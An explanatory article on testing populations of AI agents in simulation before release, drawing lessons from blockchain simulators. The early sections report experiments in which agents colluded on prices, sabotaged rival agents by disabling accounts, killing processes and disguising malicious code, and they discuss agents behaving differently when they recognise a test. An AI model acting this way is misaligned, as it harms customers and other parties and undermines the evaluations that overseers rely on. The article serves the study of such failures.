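# Testing populations of AI agents in simulation before release: lessons from blockchain network simulators

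## What blockchain simulation and AI agent testing have in common

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person or a company, such as sending messages, buying things, and writing and running code. Agents are beginning to encounter other agents as they work, and developers have started to test them in groups before release. They put many agents into an artificial market or workplace, let them interact, and look for problems. Developers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies, have run this kind of test for longer. *Blockchain Simulators* (Albshri, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2022) dates an early attempt to simulate the Bitcoin network to 2015 and lists 20 blockchain simulators as of January 2022. Developers use these simulators to find faults and bottlenecks before they change a live system, where a mistake costs real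 money.

Agents are tested in groups because agents that are safe alone can fail together. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which several agents had to get jobs through a computer system of limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Retrying after a refusal is sensible for one agent, but the queue jams when every agent does it.

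Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Anderson drew the same conclusion from events outside the laboratory in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). A group may lack a safety property that every member has, or gain a dangerous ability that no member has. Developers seldom test for this. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the safety documents that companies publish with new models, apart from some basic tests that accompanied one Anthropic model. If nobody tests for these failures before release, they first appear in use, which Anthropic expects to happen by default.

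### Blockchains and agent populations

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, without a bank or other central keeper. Suppose someone pays a plumber in bitcoin. The payer's wallet program sends a signed message to a few of the network's computers, called nodes. Each node checks the message and passes it on to its neighbours, so most of the network soon has a copy. The payment then waits in the nodes' memory pools, their lists of unconfirmed transactions, until someone gathers a batch of payments into a block and sends the block through the network in the same way. Every block carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old payment would break all the later links, and the other nodes would detect the change.

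Block creators earn newly issued coins and fees from users. On Bitcoin they are miners, who compete to add a block by spending computing power. On Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs small programs called smart contracts, they are validators, who lock up a deposit that they can lose if they break the rules. A block has limited room, so the payer in Lisbon may have to wait if other people offer higher fees. *Studying Blockchain Systems with the help of Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gurcan, 2025) treats such a network as a social organisation and an economy as well as a computer system. Users want low fees, block creators want high ones, people join and leave as they please, and nobody can explain the resulting fees by studying a few large participants.

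An AI agent acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). It consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. An agent population is a group of agents, from one developer or several, whose actions affect one another.

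*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses holiday bookings as an example. Two people want the same room on the same date, and each has a personal assistant agent. The assistants bid for the room through a third agent, and one may give way in return for a payment, which it can then spend on another errand for its user. When a few hundred thousand assistants do this in the first week of August, the negotiation becomes a market, and no single assistant's instructions determine the price of a room.

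### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group of interacting agents that nobody can see by testing each agent alone. Engineers worried about it long before language models. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul warned that as software grew and spread across networks, more of its failures would be hard to predict from its components.

Emergent behaviour differs from both ordinary bugs and misbehaviour by one agent. An ordinary bug sits in one component, and an engineer can reproduce it by running that component alone with the right input. If a booking agent charges a card twice, the fault is in the booking agent. A sales agent that lies about a price may run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still do something they forbid. But a test with one agent and a scripted customer can catch the lie.

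In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents played sellers with identical costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and an investigator who read the messages could identify the agents responsible. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings. It is normal for a shop to match a rival's price, but when every shop does so and none undercuts, customers pay more, and testing a single shop would not reveal the problem.

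Correct parts can make a faulty whole in at least two ways, according to Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Engineers may have overlooked a requirement, often because it has no meaning for any single part. "No collision" is a goal for a car and means nothing to its brakes; "competitive prices" means nothing for a lone seller. Or they may have overlooked an interaction. Write A‖B ⊢ P for "A and B running together satisfy property P". Engineers may prove that

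A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q,

and then find that A‖B‖C does not satisfy P, because something C does disturbs the dealings between A and B. All three components can be working correctly. Testing agents in pairs would miss a failure of this kind just as surely as testing them singly.

Real cases are not always so easy to classify. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes and disguised malicious code as a rival's work. Each act would count as misbehaviour if a single agent did it, but a test with one agent would have revealed none of them because the agent would have had no rivals.

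Rushby suspects that talk of emergence has "more glitter than substance", and that engineers use the word for whatever their theories do not yet explain. That may be right, but one version of the idea, which philosophers call weak emergence, matters a great deal for testing. In weak emergence, an observer can work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts, but only by simulation, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself. This is a good reason to simulate agent populations instead of reasoning about them on paper. But a simulator is itself a simpler description, so if the claim holds strictly, every simulator leaves out something that could matter.

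### Simulators, emulation, testnets and live pilots

Tests differ in how much of the real system they include. A simulator replaces the system's parts with simplified models and usually runs them in simulated time. A simulated Bitcoin network might represent each of ten thousand nodes as an entry in a computer's memory, with a location, a connection speed and a rule for handling messages. Simulating a day of traffic might take a few minutes. The simulation costs little to run, and the researcher can change any setting and run it again.

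Emulation means running the real software in an artificial environment, such as running the same Ethereum program that node operators use on a closed network with artificial delays. AI researchers generally call tests of this kind "simulation". In the pricing game, for example, the sellers were real Claude models and only the market was artificial. A simulator of that market would replace the models with simple pricing rules, or perhaps with smaller models that imitate the large ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, suggests such replacements to make larger populations feasible.

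A testnet is a public blockchain network that runs the real software with tokens that are meant to have no market value. *Networks*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, compares it to the staging server where a web company tries out changes before they reach the production site. The live network, where transactions carry real value, is called Mainnet. Anyone can get free test tokens from websites known as faucets, but some kinds became scarce and people set up markets for them. On Sepolia, the default testnet for application developers, the teams that build and test the software control the validators, while Hoodi lets anyone run one. A developer who tries a new application on Sepolia therefore learns whether it works, but little about what profit-seeking validators would do with it.

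In a live pilot, the real system does real work for a limited time or a limited number of people. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes one example, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees over one week and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better outcomes, and people with weaker ones did not notice the difference. An artificial market could have produced the gap in outcomes, but finding out whether people noticed it required real people for the agents to represent.

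### Calibration and validation

A simulator needs both calibration and validation before anyone can trust its output, and people easily confuse the two. Calibration means setting the simulator's inputs so that it resembles a particular real system. Validation means checking its outputs against real data that were not used to set those inputs.

Suppose a researcher measures how long blocks took to cross the Bitcoin network in March and enters those delays into a simulator. If the simulator reproduces the March delays, that shows only that the researcher entered them correctly. If it also predicts how often two miners produced rival blocks at nearly the same moment in April, that is evidence that the model is accurate. Testing a simulator against data it wasn't given matters more as it gains adjustable settings, because with enough of them it can fit almost any past data and still fail to predict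 new data.

AI agent testing has hardly reached this stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation is asking researchers for principled ways to use data from real deployments, both to design test environments and to evaluate how far results hold outside them. The design work is calibration and the evaluation is validation, so a team that used the same week of data for both would be testing its environment against the data used to build it. The foundation also wants researchers to specify the conditions under which a testbed's conclusions can be trusted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "validity" to mean the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour in deployment.

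### Why blockchains are a useful comparison, and where it is weak

Tomašev and his co-authors warn about agent economies by citing high-frequency stock trading, particularly the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. That is a fair precedent for speed and contagion, but blockchains are a more useful precedent for testing. Independent operators run them, and no developer can order a miner to behave as the simulation assumed. Those operators have money at stake, so some of them have a reason to look for weaknesses that the designers missed. Blockchain records are also public, so researchers who predict how a rule change will affect fees can check their prediction against the ledger afterwards, and so can their critics. By contrast, when agents deal across company boundaries, the records are usually split between separate private logs.

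The public record contains confirmed transactions, but not every message between nodes, and it doesn't show participants' motives. It still allows a kind of checking that developers of AI agents mostly can't do.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because changes in an AI agent's behaviour are harder to predict than changes in node software. Node software follows fixed rules that anyone can read, and when its developers release a new version, an outsider can compare it with the old one line by line. An AI agent interprets language, so a small change in the wording of a message can change what it does, and nobody can tell from the old version of a model how the new one will behave. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together and found that model generations coordinated in "strikingly different ways", so a developer who had tested one generation would have been wrong about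 the next. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the shared code and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and finished the work. In the experiment with rival programming languages, 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

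Agents are also less independent of each other than miners, who run separate businesses even when they use the same software. Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of the code. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies, though still less than among people.

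AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can test the same agent they will sell. A blockchain's fixed rules cover only the software. The people who own the nodes choose strategies, form alliances and quit when running a node stops being profitable, and a simulator cannot run those people. AI developers have this advantage only with their own agents, since the counterparties, the agents on the other side of the deal, may belong to strangers.

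### The transfer argument

No published work appears to make the full comparison, but several come close. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats blockchains as infrastructure that agents might use to keep records and share credit. Unlock Blockchain, a trade site, calls blockchain finance the first environment where adaptive agents dealt continuously with real capital, adversaries and one another, though this claim is about live markets rather than tests. *Agent Testnet*, a hackathon project, uses the blockchain term "testnet" for an artificial internet where developers can try out agents before release. It is closer to emulation than simulation because it runs real agents against stand-ins for ordinary web services. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what a developer would have to believe to rely on simulation as a check before release.

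1. Simulated conditions match real ones.
2. Simulated incentives match those of live markets.
3. Simulated participants behave like the real ones.
4. Agents do not act differently because they are in a test.
5. The runs cover the failures that matter.

If all five premises hold, a population of agents that causes no problems in the simulation will cause none in use. The premises can hold approximately, as long as any mismatch with reality is too small to change the outcome being studied. For example, a simulator with slightly wrong delays may still predict fees correctly. A developer needs all five premises to conclude from a clean run that a release is safe, but needs fewer to find faults, because a failure in an unrealistic test is still worth investigating.

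Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose a developer tests five hundred holiday-booking assistants in an artificial hotel market. The conditions are wrong if real hotel sites respond slowly and lose requests while the artificial ones never do. The incentives are wrong if the hotels play for points, so that nobody bothers to devise a scam that would make real money. The participants are wrong if the hotels' agents all run on the developer's own model, since real hotels will choose their own. An assistant may also recognise that the market is artificial, perhaps from implausible hotel names, and bargain more honestly than it would with a real customer's money. Even if all of this is right, the test could still be useless if no run includes an event such as an airline collapsing and every assistant trying to rebook at once.

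Blockchain developers know most of these difficulties well, but they haven't had to ask whether the software itself behaves differently in a test, as an AI agent might. Node software applies its rules the same way whether or not the tokens are worth anything, so blockchain developers have only had to ask how the people running the nodes behave when nothing is at stake.

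## How blockchain simulators work and how closely they match real networks

The first premise of the transfer argument is that simulated conditions match real ones. On a blockchain, the most important timing conditions are how long a block takes to reach the other nodes and how often two miners produce rival blocks because neither has received the other's. Simulators generally reproduce the delay of a typical block well. They are less accurate for the slowest nodes, and there is very little evidence on whether they accurately reproduce a network under attack. Some of the published agreement between simulators and real networks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers entered measured delays into a simulator and got the same delays back.

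### A simulation, event by event

Of the 20 simulators that Albshri and colleagues listed, 17 are discrete-event simulators. Such a program keeps a queue of future events, each with a scheduled time, and jumps from one event to the next. If nothing happens for nine minutes, it skips those minutes, which is why it can simulate months of Bitcoin traffic on one computer.

SimBlock (Aoki, Otsuki and colleagues, 2019), for example, simulates when miners find blocks. Real miners make a huge number of guesses, each with a tiny chance of success, so the wait for a block is random. SimBlock skips the guessing and draws the waiting time from a suitable probability distribution. Someone with twice the computing power waits half as long on average. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each run a miner, and the program draws 412 seconds for Ana, 1,090 for Ben and 413 for Chloe. It puts these three events in the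 queue in order of time.

The program takes the first event, moves the clock to 412 seconds and gives Ana a new block. It then works out when the block will reach each of her neighbours. In SimBlock, Ana's node announces the block, a neighbour asks for it, and Ana's node sends it. The program draws the travel time of each of these three messages at random around an average for the two regions involved. Transmitting the block takes additional time, equal to its size divided by the sender's upload speed or the recipient's download speed, whichever is lower. SimBlock treats the announcement and the request as having no size. With a travel time of 0.1 seconds per message and a connection of 10 megabits per second, a block of 534 kilobytes takes about 0.7 seconds to arrive.

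Ben therefore gets Ana's block at 412.7 seconds and passes it on. Chloe is several steps further away and will not get it until 414 seconds, but her own block is due at 413. She does not yet know about Ana's block, so she adds hers to the old end of the chain. The network now has two rival blocks in the same position, which is called a fork. Each node keeps the block that reached it first. Whoever finds the next block adds it to one of the two, and all the nodes then switch to the longer chain. If Ana's block wins, Chloe's becomes a stale block and earns her nothing.

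After perhaps 10,000 blocks, the program stops and calculates statistics. The two most common are the median propagation time (how long a block takes to reach half the nodes) and the stale rate (the share of blocks that end up outside the main chain).

### How often blocks compete

A short formula gives the approximate stale rate without any simulation. Let T be the average number of seconds between blocks and d the number of seconds a block takes to spread. If blocks arrive at random with an average gap of T, the chance that none arrives in the next d seconds is exp(−d/T). The chance of a competing block is therefore

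P ≈ 1 − exp(−d/T).

Bitcoin aims for one block every 600 seconds. If a block takes 10 seconds to spread, the chance that a rival block appears in that time is about 1.65 per cent. If it takes 2 seconds, the chance is about 0.33 per cent. As long as the delay is much shorter than the interval between blocks, the chance is close to the delay divided by the interval, so a network that spreads blocks five times faster has about a fifth as many forks. Shortening the interval makes forks more common. Ethereum, which used miners until 2022, produced a block roughly every 12 seconds under that system, so a delay of 2 seconds gave a rival block a chance of about 15 per cent.

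The formula assumes that nobody hears of a block for d seconds and that everybody then hears of it at once. It also slightly overstates the rate, because the miner who found the block knows about it immediately and won't compete with it. Even so, it comes close to what a full simulator produces. Alharby and van Moorsel (2020), in *BlockSim*, ran their simulator with five miners, a 600-second interval and a range of delays:

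| Delay (seconds) | Formula | BlockSim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 4 | 0.66% | 0.61% |
| 8 | 1.32% | 1.14% |
| 16 | 2.63% | 2.26% |

Anyone who knows the delay and the interval can estimate the stale rate fairly well, but predicting the delay is hard.

### What each simulator leaves out

BlockSim's users enter an average delay for blocks to travel between nodes. The program doesn't model the network's layout, its bandwidth or the way blocks pass from neighbour to neighbour. Alharby and van Moorsel left these out so that users wouldn't have to configure a network in detail. They also simplified block checking, so that a node checks only whether a new block belongs further along the chain than the last block it has.

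*CBlockSim* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2022) rewrites BlockSim in a faster programming language and adds an artificial network. For Bitcoin, the program connects nodes at random, with an average of 12 connections each, and finds the quickest route from the miner to every other node. Users can also switch the network off and enter a delay, as in BlockSim. The program models transactions in less detail, making every earlier transaction available to every node just before a miner creates a block, as if transactions spread instantly.

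The newest of the group, iblock (Scatena, Perazzo and Nardini, 2025), covers Bitcoin's economy in more detail than the others. When a miner finds a block, iblock sends it straight to every other node, with a separate random delay for each. On the real network, blocks pass from neighbour to neighbour. iblock makes this simplification because modelling every message would slow the program down.

Shadow-Bitcoin, which Miller and Jansen built in 2015, is an emulation that runs the real Bitcoin program on a virtual operating system and a virtual network. Any fault in that version of the program is therefore also present in the test. According to Scatena and colleagues, this realism makes Shadow-Bitcoin slow and hard to use. The original release also lacked SegWit, a later change to the format of Bitcoin transactions. Emulations commonly have this problem because the real software they run goes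 out of date.

| Program | How a block travels | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| SimBlock | From neighbour to neighbour, with regional delays and bandwidth | Individual transactions; private links between miners |
| BlockSim | After a delay that the user sets | Network map, bandwidth, most checks on blocks |
| CBlockSim | By the quickest route across an artificial network | Transaction delays; the real network map |
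| iblock | Directly to every node, after a random delay | Neighbours and the messages between them |
| Shadow-Bitcoin | Through the real program on a virtual network | Real internet conditions; later versions of the software |

Scatena and colleagues compare iblock with six earlier simulators on seven features: variable transaction fees, variable transaction sizes, unspent coins (which Bitcoin records in place of account balances), variable block sizes, variable intervals between blocks, adjustments to mining difficulty, and support for large simulations. They credit iblock with all seven, the simulator that Gervais, Karame and colleagues built for *On the Security and Performance of Proof of Work Blockchains* in 2016 with three, BlockSim with two, and SimBlock with none.

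This comparison is a little unfair to the older programs. SimBlock and BlockSim both draw a random waiting time for every block, so both seem to deserve the credit for variable intervals that neither gets. More seriously, none of the seven features concerns how blocks travel, where iblock is simpler than SimBlock. A node in iblock doesn't depend on its neighbours, so the program can't show what happens when they disappear or refuse to pass blocks on. SimBlock is therefore better for studying attacks on the network, though iblock is better for studying fees.

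The simplification makes iblock fast. It simulated six hours of a 30-node network in 10 seconds, while BlockSim's more detailed mode took over seven hours.

### Agreement that follows from the inputs

Researchers have checked some parts of blockchain simulators much more often than others. Albshri and colleagues counted nine simulators whose developers had tested some measure of the network layer, such as propagation time, and seven whose developers had tested the consensus layer, which covers forks. Only one had been tested on miners' rewards.

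Alharby and van Moorsel collected a month of Bitcoin and Ethereum data in 2018 and set BlockSim's inputs to match. Ethereum's stale rate counts "uncles", which are stale blocks that a later block references so that their miners get a partial reward.

| | Bitcoin, measured | Bitcoin, simulated | Ethereum, measured | Ethereum, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks per day | 146 | 143 | 6,083 | 6,079 |
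| Stale rate | 0.025% | 0.049% | 12.56% | 12.55% |
| Transactions per second | 2.69 | 2.66 | 5.99 | 6.96 |

Much of this match follows arithmetically from the inputs. The inputs for Bitcoin included a block interval of 596 seconds, so the simulator was bound to produce about 145 blocks a day. They also included the size of a block and of an average transaction. Dividing block size by transaction size, and then by the interval, gives about 2.6 transactions per second. Bitcoin's stale rates are too small to compare, since over a month they amount to roughly one block in the real network and two in the simulated one.

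The uncle rate is better evidence. Alharby and van Moorsel entered a measured delay of 2.3 seconds but not the number of forks, which the simulator predicted almost exactly. This supports the part of the program that turns delays into forks. It doesn't support any prediction about delays, because the program made none. The simulated transaction rate for Ethereum is also useful evidence because it could have been wrong. It came out 16 per cent too high, and the researchers suspect their sample of 5,000 transactions was too small.

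They also compared BlockSim with earlier studies, but this comparison is weaker than it appears because three of the four stale rates they list as "measured" come from simulations by Gervais and colleagues. For Litecoin, a currency based on Bitcoin's software, the listed rate is 1.82 per cent, which Gervais and colleagues got by simulating Bitcoin-sized blocks at Litecoin's faster pace. When they measured the real Litecoin network, whose blocks are much smaller, they found 0.27 per cent. BlockSim's 1.88 per cent is therefore close to another simulator's result but about seven times the real rate.

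CBlockSim is the clearest case of a simulator's results reproducing its inputs. With the artificial network switched off, Ma and colleagues entered an average delay of 0.7 seconds for both Bitcoin and Ethereum, and the program drew each delay from an exponential distribution. Any exponential distribution with that average has a median of 0.49 seconds and a 90th percentile of 1.61 seconds, meaning that nine deliveries out of ten take 1.61 seconds or less. The simulator produced these same figures for both blockchains. The simulated median is close to the 0.5 seconds observed on both networks, but the real 90th percentile was 1.75 seconds on Ethereum and 3.3 seconds on Bitcoin.

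Switching the artificial network on gives a fairer test:

| | Median delay | 90th percentile | Stale rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, observed | 0.5 s | 3.3 s | 0.06% |
| Bitcoin, simulated | 0.35 s | 1.34 s | 0.08% |
| Ethereum, observed | 0.5 s | 1.75 s | 5.36% |
| Ethereum, simulated | 0.51 s | 1.72 s | 5.15% |

The results for Ethereum are very good. For Bitcoin, the simulated network is too fast, especially among the slow nodes. The real network took about two and a half times as long as the simulated one to reach the 90th percentile. A simulator can therefore be roughly right about a typical node but badly wrong about the slowest tenth.

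Scatena and colleagues checked iblock's results mainly against theory. They simulated 62 nodes for three days, 30 times, and got an average of 425.57 blocks, compared with the 432 that Bitcoin's rules imply. They also simulated selfish mining, in which a miner hides new blocks so that competitors waste their effort. It became profitable once the miner had about a third of the computing power, as earlier theory predicts for a miner whose blocks never win a tie. These results suggest that the program applies Bitcoin's rules correctly, but they don't show whether its random delays resemble real ones.

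Developers of AI agents can better check a simulated market by comparing it with real data they didn't enter, such as how many bookings fail because two agents want the same room. If they entered the response times of real hotel websites, they will learn nothing about the simulation's accuracy from getting those times back.

### The relay network and the stale rate

SimBlock predicts delays from the speed of connections between regions, so checking its predictions against measurements tests the network model. Aoki and colleagues compared its results with measurements from 2015 and 2016 and with those of the earlier simulator by Gervais and colleagues, using the same settings.

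| | Bitcoin | Litecoin | Dogecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay, measured | 8.7 s | 1.02 s | 0.98 s |
| Median delay, Gervais and colleagues | 9.42 s | 0.86 s | 0.83 s |
| Median delay, SimBlock | 8.94 s | 0.85 s | 0.82 s |
| Stale rate, measured | 0.41% | 0.27% | 0.62% |
| Stale rate, Gervais and colleagues | 1.85% | 0.24% | 0.79% |
| Stale rate, SimBlock | 0.58% | 0.30% | 0.80% |

All the simulated delays are within a fifth of the measured ones. For a delay of 8.7 seconds, however, the fork formula gives Bitcoin a stale rate of about 1.4 per cent. The real rate was 0.41 per cent, which corresponds to a delay of 2.5 seconds. The most likely explanation is that the measured delay describes ordinary nodes, while forks depend on how fast miners receive blocks from one another. Many large miners had private connections or belonged to a relay network, a separate system for passing blocks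 quickly between members.

Gervais and colleagues varied how miners shared blocks in their simulator. The simulated stale rate was 1.85 per cent when no miner used the relay network or sent blocks without first announcing them, and 0.14 per cent when every miner did both. The real rate, 0.41 per cent, fell in between, and they concluded that some miners used these shortcuts and others didn't. That is reasonable, but the two simulated rates differ by a factor of 13, so many other real rates would also have fallen between them. Adjusting the share of miners using shortcuts until the simulator gave 0.41 per cent would have calibrated the simulator without validating it.

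It isn't clear which shortcut matters more. In another set of runs, sending blocks without an announcement cut the stale rate from 1.51 to 0.13 per cent by itself, and adding the relay network made no further difference at Bitcoin's normal block size. Aoki and colleagues attribute SimBlock's error on Bitcoin to the missing relay network. This could explain why SimBlock's rate is higher than the real one, but not why it is less than a third of the other simulator's, since neither run included a relay network and the median delays were almost the same. One possible cause of that gap is the distribution of computing power among miners, which Aoki and colleagues had to assume because they couldn't measure it.

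How much an error like this matters depends on the question. Gervais and colleagues used stale rates to calculate how large a payment must be for an attacker to profit from spending the same coins twice. For an attacker with 30 per cent of the computing power and a merchant who waits for six blocks, the threshold was 12.52 block rewards at a stale rate of 1.51 per cent and 12.88 at 0.13 per cent. A twelvefold error in the stale rate therefore changes the result by 3 per cent. That is accurate enough to judge whether six blocks are enough, but the same error would be too large for estimating how much income miners lose to forks.

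### The October 2026 gossip study

The most thorough recent validation is in *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (Li, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends SimBlock to cover four gossip protocols, which are the rules by which nodes pass messages to their neighbours. Bitcoin's nodes connect more or less at random. Polkadot arranges about 600 validators in a grid, and each sends messages to everyone in its row and column. Ethereum's nodes score their neighbours and drop those that deliver poorly. Solana cuts each block into small pieces, adds spare ones, and sends each piece down a different tree of nodes. A node can rebuild the block from half of the pieces.

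The researchers measured how closely the curve of simulated arrival times matched the curve of times that unmodified nodes had recorded on the live networks.

| Network | Source of live data | Simulated nodes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Block announcements, published data retrieved in September 2022 | 10,000 | 0.93 |
| Polkadot | One hour of reports from nodes, September 2026 | 600 | 0.99 |
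| Ethereum | Four weeks of reports from volunteers' nodes, September 2026 | 6,000 | 0.95 |
| Solana | Reports from validators that chose to share data | 700 | 0.94 |

Li and colleagues didn't enter the arrival times as inputs, so this is stronger evidence than BlockSim's or CBlockSim's matching medians. One basic simulator, with suitable additions, also came close to all four protocols, which are very different from one another.

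The live data are biased toward Europe, however. Polkadot nodes that send reports are in Europe more often than validators in general, and most of the volunteers who record Ethereum's blocks are there too. Li and colleagues therefore placed most of the simulated nodes in Europe as well. That is the right way to make the comparison, but it shows only that the simulation matches the sample, not the whole network. Validators in São Paulo or Singapore may wait longer, and the comparison contains little information about them.

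A correlation can also hide large errors among the slowest nodes. Suppose that on a real network 20 per cent of nodes have a block after one second, 60 per cent after two, 90 per cent after three, 93 per cent after four, 96 per cent after five and all of them after six. A simulator matches the first three figures but delivers the block to every node by the fourth second. The correlation between the two curves is 0.996, although at four seconds one real node in 14 still doesn't have the block. The steep early rise, which both curves share, largely determines the correlation. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be perfect if every value on one curve were half the value on the other.

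Li and colleagues also discarded delays of more than 6 seconds on Polkadot and more than 12 seconds on Ethereum before making the comparison. For Ethereum, they measured the time until 95 per cent of the observers had seen a block. Discarding long delays was sensible on Polkadot, where they come from nodes that have stalled or are catching up after a break. But some nodes may be slow because they have few good connections, and those would be among the first that an attacker could cut off. A better test would report the simulated and real times for the slowest tenth and the slowest hundredth of nodes, as the CBlockSim paper does for the slowest tenth.

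### From normal traffic to attacks

All four correlations come from the benign setting, with normal traffic and no attacker. Li and colleagues then used the simulator mainly to study attacks. In their model, an attacker takes over some of the nodes and stops them from forwarding messages. They measured coverage, the share of nodes that eventually receive a message. In many of these systems, more than two-thirds of the validators must agree on a block, so if coverage falls below that level, the blockchain may stop making progress.

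In a random network of 1,000 nodes with about eight connections each, an attacker who took over 30 per cent of the nodes, starting with the best connected, left coverage at 68.15 per cent, which was just enough. With 32 per cent taken over, coverage fell to 65.51 per cent, which was too low. Solana did worst, and the simulations suggest that if a third of its nodes failed, only about 30 per cent of all nodes could still rebuild blocks from the pieces they received. Polkadot's grid held up best, but delivering one message to 1,000 nodes took about 20 times as much data as on Solana.

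A good match in normal traffic doesn't show that these results are right. Normally, a block reaches a node by the fastest of several routes, so its arrival time reveals little about the others. Two networks with identical arrival times can have very different numbers of spare routes. When an attacker closes the fast routes, the number and quality of the spare ones determine whether the block arrives at all. In Li and colleagues' results, the four protocols had similar coverage in a network of 1,000 nodes with no attacker, and only the attacks revealed how much they differed.

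The live data also can't confirm the simulator's figures for coverage, which the attacks affect and the conclusions about them depend on. The validation compared arrival times, which only nodes that have received a block can report. The margin between success and failure was sometimes less than three percentage points, so a modest error could reverse a result.

Li and colleagues give several reasons for using a simulator. Attacking live networks would have harmed real users and put their money at risk. The researchers also couldn't have changed the size of a live network to see how this affected the outcome. These are good reasons to use a simulator, but they aren't evidence that it is accurate.

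Their second argument is that the simulated attacks agree with mathematical analysis. In both, an attacker who takes over all eight neighbours of a node also silences that node, so blocking a two-thirds majority requires taking over less than a third of the network. This agreement is good evidence that the program contains no serious mistakes, but the analysis and the simulator both assume random connections, so both will be wrong if the real network has a different shape.

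On Solana and Polkadot, anyone can work out from public records which validators send messages to which, so simulations can copy the real connections. The connections on Ethereum and Bitcoin aren't public, but researchers have mapped Goerli, an Ethereum testnet, by sending it specially designed transactions. The default was eight connections per node, but many of Goerli's 1,355 nodes had more than 100, and a few had about 700. A random network with an average of eight connections per node has no hubs like these. If Ethereum's live network resembles Goerli, an attacker who finds the hubs could do more damage than simulations of random networks suggest.

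An inaccurate simulation can still support a warning, provided its known errors all make the danger look smaller. Li and colleagues gave all the simulated Solana validators an equal stake, the deposit that determines how much say each has. Real stakes are very unequal. When the researchers repeated the test with real stakes and had the attacker target the largest validators first, messages stopped spreading entirely. The simplification had made Solana look safer than it is, so correcting it strengthens the warning.

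Other errors may make the simulated network look more fragile than a real one. The simulator leaves out operators, who would notice an attack and reconnect their nodes, and it leaves out the other means by which a node can often get a message it missed. For Ethereum's protocol, the simulations showed coverage falling to about 10 per cent in small networks with no attacker, when messages were large and infrequent. The researchers' settings required each neighbour to deliver at least ten messages per second, so nodes dropped honest neighbours that had nothing to send. Ethereum's live network hasn't collapsed in this way, so the result is best read as a warning to anyone who copies those settings to a quieter network.

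Nodes that leave and rejoin, which engineers call churn, add to the uncertainty. Aoki and colleagues' original tests of SimBlock used a fixed number of nodes. Li and colleagues added churn based on measurements of Bitcoin, where a typical node stays online for about 20 hours and then goes offline for about 7. When half of the simulated nodes came and went like this, messages reached only about 85 per cent of the network, again with no attacker. But they applied Bitcoin's pattern to all four blockchains. A hobbyist can switch off a Bitcoin node at night, but a validator on Polkadot or Solana loses income by going offline and probably does so less often. The simulated locations and connection speeds in the attack runs also came from Bitcoin, so the version of the simulator that the researchers attacked differed slightly from the one that matched Polkadot's arrival times.

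These arguments make the ranking of the protocols more believable than the exact percentages. Polkadot's grid has far more spare routes than Solana's trees, and it is hard to think of a realistic correction to the delays that would change the ranking. But an operator shouldn't rely on the simulation to determine whether a particular network fails at 30 or 32 per cent.

### Holesky and faults in real software

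All of these simulators except Shadow-Bitcoin assume that the software on each node works. In February 2025, an Ethereum testnet called Holesky failed because of faults in its node software.

Ethereum's developers tried an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky first. Every Ethereum node runs two programs. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client works with other nodes to agree on the next block. Several independent teams write each kind of client, so that a mistake by one team won't bring down the whole network. Among other changes, Pectra required execution clients to read new validators' deposits from the records of a smart contract called the deposit contract.

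Three of the execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky's deposit contract. Soon after the upgrade took effect on 24 February, a block containing a deposit arrived. The three clients processed it incorrectly and accepted it, while other clients, such as Erigon and Reth, rejected it as invalid. Most of Holesky's validators were using one of the three, so the majority voted for a chain that correct software would not accept, and the network split.

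Correcting the address was easy, but getting the validators back onto the right chain was much harder. Contradictory votes cost a validator part of its deposit, so validators run software that blocks them. This meant that validators that had voted for the invalid chain couldn't simply switch to the correct one. The consensus clients also had trouble finding the correct chain among many competing branches, and some ran short of memory. Holesky went about two weeks without finality, the point at which the network treats a block as permanent, and regained it on 10 March.

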